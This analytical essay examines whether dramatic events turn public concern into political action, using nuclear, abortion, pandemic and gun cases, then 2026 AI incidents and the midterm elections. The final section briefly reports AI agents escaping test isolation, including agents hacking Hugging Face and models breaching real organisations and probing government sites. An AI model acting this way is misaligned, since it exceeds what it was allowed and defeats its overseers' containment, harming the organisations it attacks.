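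*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) focuses more on how attention ends. In its "issue-attention cycle", experts worry about a problem before the public does. Dramatic events then cause public alarm, along with optimism that society can fix the problem quickly. Interest declines as people gradually learn what they would have to give up for a solution. Some become discouraged or bored, and others avoid thinking about the problem because it feels threatening. On this account, people may start avoiding a danger only after a period of intense concern about it.

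Downs's issue-attention cycle is hard to refute because he doesn't specify which problems go through it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that he applies the cycle to "most key domestic problems" but also says that not all major problems go through it. If an issue held the public's attention for years after the costs of solving it became clear, that would count against him only if he had first said that the cycle applied to it. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of his article, notes that the economy is a perennial concern in Gallup's polls while other issues come and go.

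Peters and Hogwood tested part of the theory by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where they could make the comparison, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it. This supports Downs's claim that agencies and programmes outlast the public interest that created them. But the federal government might have become more active in these areas anyway, and the pattern is weak in some areas. In transport, for example, 19% of all activity came in the decade after the peak, compared with an average of 17% in each of the three decades before the peak.

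People can also stay concerned about a problem after it stops getting much attention. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that Americans had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had not disappeared.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, though researchers have found little or no effect on health. In CBS News polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979. The accident therefore changed people's opinions of nuclear power as well as how much attention they paid to it.

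Opponents of nuclear power had already organised by 1977, when police arrested about 1,400 protesters at the Seabrook site in New Hampshire. In September 1979 about 200,000 people attended an anti-nuclear rally in New York. But Congress did not ban new plants, and in 1980 Maine voted 59% to 41% to keep its reactor open.

The lasting change came through regulation, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require detailed emergency plans for the area around each plant. This requirement still had effects long after most Americans had stopped thinking about Three Mile Island. Local officials on Long Island refused to take part in planning an evacuation, which helped stop the finished Shoreham plant from ever operating commercially.

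US utilities were ordering far fewer nuclear reactors even before the accident. They ordered about 40 in 1973 and only 2 in 1978, mainly because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The accident made this decline worse, although campaigners sometimes credit it with ending the construction of nuclear plants in the United States.

### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

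No single disaster started the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980, the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Local peace groups and churches took up the idea, while the Reagan administration's military build-up and talk of surviving a nuclear war made the danger seem closer. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That November, voters backed a freeze in eight of nine statewide referendums.

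In polls, around 70% of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but support dropped sharply when the question suggested that the Soviet Union might cheat. In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for a freeze by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the idea. In 1984, Walter Mondale ran for president in favour of a freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan. The freeze campaign had turned widespread fear into marches and local votes, but most Americans chose their president for other reasons.

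*The Day After*, the nuclear war film that ABC broadcast in November 1983, is the best available test of whether a vivid portrayal of danger can cause people to act. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the film's audience at about 100 million. According to The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023), 62% of the televisions in use that night were tuned to it.

For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. This is evidence against a simple version of the avoidance theory,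 in which frightened people who feel powerless always avoid the issue.

Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed partly to the publicity around it. Other news may have contributed too. At about the same time, according to a University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell, Carl Sagan and other scientists were publicising "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities could freeze crops and endanger humanity.

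Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it aired. Views on nuclear war and the arms build-up barely changed. To see whether people acted, the researchers also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement against nuclear weapons. Support for Reagan unexpectedly rose. ABC had followed the film with an interview in which Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, defended the administration's policy, so some people may have been responding to him.

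The two studies are compatible. People can feel more afraid, and even intend to do something, without changing their minds about missiles or writing to Congress. Fiske's review found that the extra attention faded within weeks. Most viewers already knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, and the film gave them little new reason to think one was likely. A real accident differs from a film because it also provides evidence about the danger.

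The film may have mattered more through its effect on President Reagan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes it as a turning point in foreign policy and notes that Reagan, shortly after seeing it, spoke of his dream of banishing nuclear weapons from the Earth. A few years later, he and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole category of nuclear missiles. But Reagan had said in March 1983, before he saw the film, that he wanted to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Gorbachev did not take power until 1985. In a diary entry quoted by Mental Floss, Reagan wrote that the film "left me greatly depressed" and concluded that the country must "do all we can to have a deterrent", which was already his policy.

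### Fukushima and Germany

Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades by 2011. A government that included the Greens had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. Campaigners had already planned a protest for 12 March 2011, which turned out to be the day after the tsunami in Japan. About 60,000 people formed a human chain from a nuclear plant to Stuttgart.

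Stuttgart is the capital of Baden-Württemberg, which was due to hold a state election on 27 March. Merkel suspended the extension on 14 March, and the government soon took the oldest reactors offline. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with business leaders, her economics minister linked the decision to the coming elections. The Greens still doubled their share of the vote in Baden-Württemberg to 24%, and the state got its first Green premier. In June, the national parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all nuclear plants by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

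Public opinion in Germany had changed fairly little. Soon after the Fukushima accident, WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling companies, asked people in 47 countries for their current view of nuclear energy and the view they remembered having before. The share with an unfavourable view rose from 64% to 72% in Germany, compared with a rise from 28% to 47% in Japan. People may have misremembered their earlier views.

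Germany abandoned nuclear power after the Fukushima accident but Japan, where it happened, did not, which suggests that a change in public opinion isn't enough. Japan's reactors stopped for long periods, and large crowds protested outside the prime minister's office in the summer of 2012. But the Liberal Democratic Party, which had promoted nuclear power for decades, won that December's election easily and later restarted some reactors. Germany had a strong antinuclear party and an election 16 days after the accident. Its parliament had also approved a phase-out before, so the accident gave opponents a chance to restore a policy they had recently lost.

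Germany kept that policy after public support for it had faded. When the last reactors closed in 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought giving up nuclear power was wrong.

### The end of *Roe v. Wade*

On 24 June 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, allowing states to ban abortion. In March, 61% of Americans had told Pew Research Center that they wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases, and 62% said so after the ruling. But the share of registered voters who called abortion very important to their vote rose from 43% in March to 56% in August, and from 46% to 71% among Democratic voters.

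This is the clearest case here of latent concern becoming active, because abortion's priority changed without a change in opinion about it. In Wlezien's model, the ruling greatly widened the gap between what supporters of abortion rights wanted and what they had, so abortion would have become a bigger problem for them even if they gave the issue no more weight than before.

Groups such as Planned Parenthood had supporters, money and lawyers ready. In August 2022, 59% of voters in Kansas, a state Donald Trump had won by 15 points, rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Campaigners in Michigan submitted about 750,000 signatures to put abortion rights on the ballot, and won in November. The abortion-rights side won in all six states that voted on abortion that year. Republicans took the House, but by a much smaller margin than many forecasters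 had expected with inflation so high.

Ballot measures let people act on their opinion about abortion without changing parties. In 2024, Missouri voters approved a right to abortion and chose Trump by about 18 points. Most voters see no clear difference between the parties on AI, so state ballot measures might similarly reveal concern that doesn't show up in elections for Congress. Even on abortion, though, the surge in political action did not restore the national right. Congress has passed no law to replace *Roe*, and more than a dozen states have enforced near-total bans.

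### COVID-19 and preparing for the next pandemic

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and in April 2020 45% of people Gallup polled called it the country's most important problem. DeLeo and colleagues compared the pandemic with Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden like an earthquake or confined to one place, and officials knew of it before the public did.

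The pandemic still took over the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues modelled how often the *Congressional Record*, which records what members say in Congress, mentioned new diseases between 1995 and 2020. They report that about 1.7 million more COVID-19 cases in a quarter went with almost 70% more entries. The effect was probably larger than that. In a standard model of this kind, a coefficient of 0.706 multiplies the expected count by

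$$e^{0.706} \approx 2.03,$$

which is an increase of about 103%. Suddenness and a definite location are therefore not necessary for an event to seize attention, and a slow danger that becomes severe enough can do so too.

By the end of September 2020, Congress had passed eleven COVID-19 laws, including one worth \$2 trillion, to pay for testing, treatment and economic relief. DeLeo and colleagues found nothing in these laws intended to prevent a similar crisis. The one exception they noted to the pattern of emergency spending was that Congress changed the rules on government loans after small businesses complained. Those businesses were an identifiable group with a specific demand, while nobody had an equally strong personal interest in preventing the next pandemic.

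September 2020 was too early to judge the longer-term response, but later events fit the same pattern. In 2021, the Biden administration proposed a \$65 billion plan to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress funded little of it. By mid-2022, the share of people naming the virus as the country's top problem had fallen to low single digits. A law passed in December 2022 created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which the Trump administration left largely unstaffed in 2025. The pandemic also mobilised people against public health measures, and by September 2021 more than half the states had passed laws weakening health officials' powers.

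### Mass shootings and federal gun law

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In Gallup's polls, support for stricter gun laws rose from 43% in 2011 to 58% within days of the shooting, then fell to 49% by the following October. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. In April 2013, 54 senators voted for a bill to extend the checks, but it needed 60 to proceed.

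The political response to mass shootings has varied with who holds power. Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying rifles within a month of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, after students there campaigned for stricter laws. Congress passed its first major gun-safety law in nearly 30 years in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The law was narrow and did not require background checks for every sale.

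More attention to a danger doesn't guarantee the response that campaigners want. School shootings attract attention but don't usually change policy. DeLeo and colleagues suggest this is because both sides of a very divisive issue rush to promote their own explanation and solution. After a shooting, one side may call for fewer guns and the other for armed guards. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin reported in 2020 that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the state where it happened and, where Republicans controlled the legislature, 75% more laws that loosened gun restrictions.

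Public grief can lead to national gun laws when the political conditions are different, as they were in Australia. In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks, John Howard, a conservative prime minister who had just won a large majority, got the states to agree to ban most semi-automatic rifles. The Labor opposition supported him.

### Conditions for lasting action

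The table rates the cases on five conditions that might explain why some events led to action. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Organised groups | Simple demand | Someone to blame | Identifiable victims | Vote within a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | Plant owner and regulator | Few | Local | Stricter rules, no ban |
| Freeze campaign | Yes | Yes | Reagan and Soviet leaders | No | Yes | Local victories, no freeze |
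| *The Day After* | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Fictional | Just under | No measurable policy effect |
| Fukushima, in Germany | Yes | Yes | Merkel's coalition | Abroad | Yes | Nuclear exit |
| End of *Roe* | Yes | Yes | Supreme Court and Republicans | Yes | Yes | State protections |
| COVID-19 preparedness | Weak | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Mostly temporary relief |
| Sandy Hook | Yes, on both sides | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No federal vote | No federal law |

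Existing organisations and a simple demand look more important than identifiable victims. Sandy Hook did not lead to the political action campaigners sought, even though people knew the names and faces of the 20 murdered children, and Germany acted after Fukushima although nobody there had been harmed. Both clear successes had existing organisations and a simple demand, which pandemic preparedness largely lacked. These are not enough for success, though, because the freeze campaign had them too.

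Germany and the abortion cases also had a vote soon afterwards that gave people a direct way to act. Opponents were less able to block change in these cases, because Merkel's coalition chose to reverse its own policy and state ballot measures bypassed hostile legislatures, whereas the freeze and the background checks both failed in the Senate. The five conditions therefore seem better at explaining whether people mobilise than whether a law passes.

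The subject of an event also matters. Signé describes a 2024 study in which Schiff found that public attention to AI on social media led members of Congress to pay more attention to it, but only when people were discussing its economic effects, not its ethics. An event that threatens jobs may therefore reach the political agenda more easily than one that raises a question about human survival.

These cases are a poor sample for drawing general rules, because people remember Fukushima and *Roe* partly on account of what followed. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10 out of 100 shocking events lead to a major law, and that campaigners were already organised in 8 of those 10. This sounds like strong evidence that organisation matters. But if campaigners were also organised in 72 of the 90 failures, the success rate is 10% with or without them:

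$$\frac{8}{8+72} = \frac{2}{2+18} = 10\%.$$

If they were organised in only 18 of the failures, the success rate is 31% with them and 3% without. To tell these situations apart, researchers have to follow every event of a certain kind, including those most people have forgotten, and not just the successes. DeLeo and colleagues report that research on disasters suggests a single event usually isn't enough to create an opportunity for new policy, and that opportunities tend to come after a community has experienced the same problem several times.

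## Did the AI incidents of 2026 make AI a voting issue?

AI companies disclosed several incidents in the four months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The elections were an early chance to see whether repeated trouble with AI makes political action more likely.

From 11 to 13 July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, it took OpenAI until 20 July to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached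 three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September.

The September warnings came from the heads of AI companies. On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

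As far as the companies disclosed, the incidents hurt nobody, which made them weaker focusing events than a reactor accident or a school shooting. The main polls on AI came in the second half of September, two months after the Hugging Face attack but only days after Amodei's essay. They therefore can't show whether any rise in concern was a reaction to the attack or to the warnings.

### Concern in September

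In a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That total includes 17% who said it was "almost certain" that AI could do so, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned.

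These figures are far above the 43% who told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, but the questions differ too much to show that concern rose. Someone can agree that AI "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it very unlikely. Mildly worded questions also produced high figures before the incidents. EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), a press release and therefore a weak source, cites a December 2025 YouGov poll in which 77% were concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity.

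Answers to questions that pollsters repeated with the same wording changed very little. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it described as little changed from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest share since the pollsters began asking the question in March. But if the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a 3-point difference.

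YouGov's extinction question is a partial exception because of the rise among liberals, though some of that may have come before July.

AI agents acting without permission carried out the July attack, but people worried more about humans misusing AI. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents harming it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, also found more worry about misuse than about AI models acting on their own, though most people worried about both. Some of those who fear misuse may also fear extinction, since a person could use AI to design a deadly virus.

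Many people wanted AI companies to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In Politico's poll, 48% chose pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and 31% chose continuing, because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Support for a halt was lower when people could choose a milder option. CBS found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

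In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% considered the warnings marketing. People could evidently accept a warning from someone they distrusted, since 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

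### Where voters ranked AI

A poll that asks the same ranking question every few weeks is a better way to see whether AI became a higher priority. The polling firm Echelon Insights asks likely voters to choose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list. The list did not include AI in the *October 2025 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2025), but it did by the following spring. The table uses figures from Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and the matching reports for June and July.

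| Dates (2026) | AI is the biggest issue | AI is the biggest or second biggest | AI will be more harmful than helpful for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–20 April | 1% | 3% | 37% |
| 11–14 June | 1% | 4% | 43% |
| 9–13 July | 2% | 4% | 39% |

The July poll ended three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so all three readings are a baseline from before the incidents. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents. In a later poll of that size, the 4% would have to rise to about 6% or 7% for the change to be unlikely to be due to chance. Small changes would be weak evidence that the incidents had an effect, since the share who expected AI to be harmful (last column) rose 6 points and then fell 4 before the public had heard of the attack.

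Many voters also had no firm view of how politicians were handling AI. In July 2026, 22% were unsure about President Trump's record on it, compared with 3% on the economy. Pew Research Center (2026) found in the same month that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Pew's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026) reported that economic issues came first by a wide margin when voters were asked which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates in their district to talk about.

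By October, 44% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote. That put it 11th of 16 issues, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and ahead of environment and climate policy (41%). The economy was far ahead at 84%.

The percentages for the 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. The 44% who said this about AI would therefore not necessarily base their votes on it. That figure is compatible with the 4% in July who put AI among the country's top two issues, and comparing the two figures cannot show that AI's priority rose between July and October.

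WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll said they were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. But respondents did not have to weigh AI against other issues. A Republican voter who likes guardrails but cares more about immigration could say yes and still vote for a Republican candidate who opposes them.

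### What the exit polls found

AI came up in the vote through the issue of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls, though not the most important issue. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

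Large majorities opposed having a data centre in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground state. In each state for which CBS gave results, majorities of urban, suburban and rural voters were opposed. Two Democrats who made data centres central to their campaigns won their races, Sherrod Brown for Senate in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa for governor of Texas.

CBS says that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates, because most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats. That pattern could appear even if data centres changed nobody's vote. In Quinnipiac's poll, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed a local AI data centre. Imagine an electorate split equally between the two parties, in which everyone votes for their own party whatever happens. Among opponents of data centres, the Democratic share of the vote would be

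$$\frac{85}{85+55} \approx 61\%,$$

and among everyone else it would be 15/(15 + 45), or 25%. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans.

The wins in Ohio and Texas are weak evidence too, because Democrats did well in many places. They gained Senate seats in Texas, Kansas, Iowa, Ohio and North Carolina, according to WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). In the survey it describes, of more than 100,000 voters, young and Hispanic voters moved sharply towards the Democrats, and most voters said inflation had caused them hardship. CBS News (2026) attributes the national result to the economy and to opposition to Trump and his policies on tariffs, immigration and Iran, and does not mention AI. Data centres may have helped Brown or Hinojosa, but showing this would require comparing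 them with similar candidates who ignored the subject.

### What people dislike about data centres

People who vote against a data centre may be worried about dangerous AI or just about noise. In the June Echelon poll, 62% opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 53% opposed one for ordinary digital services, such as online searches and video streaming. Naming AI added only 9 points, so most of the opposition would probably have existed even if the data centre weren't for AI.

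Local concerns explain much of the rest. In the same poll, 78% believed data centres put too much strain on the power grid, 74% that they use too much of the local water supply, 60% that they lower property values and 59% that they make constant, disruptive noise. Residents made similar complaints in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

Echelon Insights' *August 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026) found that likely voters favoured a ban on data centres near them by 52% to 33%, but switched to allowing them when the question added conditions on such things as electricity rates and property taxes. The switch is good evidence that local costs drive much of the opposition, since people who opposed a data centre mainly because AI might kill everyone would have little reason to change their minds over a lower electricity bill. But it doesn't show that the people who switched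 are unafraid of AI. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably accept the conditions, since the company would otherwise build elsewhere and the danger would be the same.

The timing also suggests that the incidents were not the main cause. Much of the rise in opposition that the Annenberg survey found probably came before the attack, since the survey's second round took place in June and July. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported in July that opposition had grown since December. The incidents may have added to a movement that was already growing.

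General distrust of AI explains some of the opposition to data centres. In the CBS exit polls, voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. People who dislike the technology have less reason to put up with a data centre's noise. A fight over a local data centre could also turn people against AI.

Unlike the risk of extinction, data centres involved specific decisions that voters could attribute to particular politicians. In Pew's October survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them. Among supporters of Republican candidates, 44% disliked such leaders and 14% liked them, so even a Republican politician had more to lose than gain by supporting one. WSHU reports that leaders in Connecticut and New York have approved moratoriums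 or spoken out against the projects. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said that towns have a right to refuse a project under their planning and zoning powers.

### Did fear of extinction have its own effect?

Some campaigns were about AI regulation itself, which is closer to catastrophic risk than a zoning dispute is. Groups for and against regulating AI spent roughly \$60 million on one Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June, according to EIN Presswire. The primary took place before the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents could not have caused this spending.

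The figure also needs checking. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent just over \$55 million on all the 2026 races by that point. Both figures can be right only if other donors paid for some of the Manhattan campaign. Spending on this scale shows that companies and donors care about AI rules, but it is much weaker evidence that voters do. People who want such rules may also be thinking of jobs or children's safety rather than extinction.

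Common Dreams also describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. Roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI companies' super PACs. Resentment of rich donors would explain the second answer just as well as fear of extinction. About 72% were also concerned about election spending by a group unrelated to AI, the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC.

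People who have one fear about AI tend to have others, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of fearing extinction on how they vote. CBS found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Even if voters who feared extinction had swung towards candidates who favoured regulation, they could have done so because they feared unemployment.

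It is also unclear whether September's fear lasted until the vote. Election day came more than three months after the Hugging Face disclosure and seven weeks after Amodei's essay. The attention that followed *The Day After* faded in less time than that. In the exit polls, more voters thought AI would harm society than help it, but that view was already common before July, so voters could have held it even if they had forgotten the incidents.

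There is fairly good evidence that AI became a secondary voting issue in 2026 in the form of data centres, but little evidence that the incidents or fear of extinction caused this. An exit poll could separate the motives by asking everyone who called AI a major factor to say, in their own words, what worried them about it. Researchers could also compare places where a data centre was planned with similar places where none was. If AI affected votes only in the first group, voters were probably reacting to the data centre. An effect in both would suggest wider concerns, and the exit poll answers could show how often these were about extinction or jobs.
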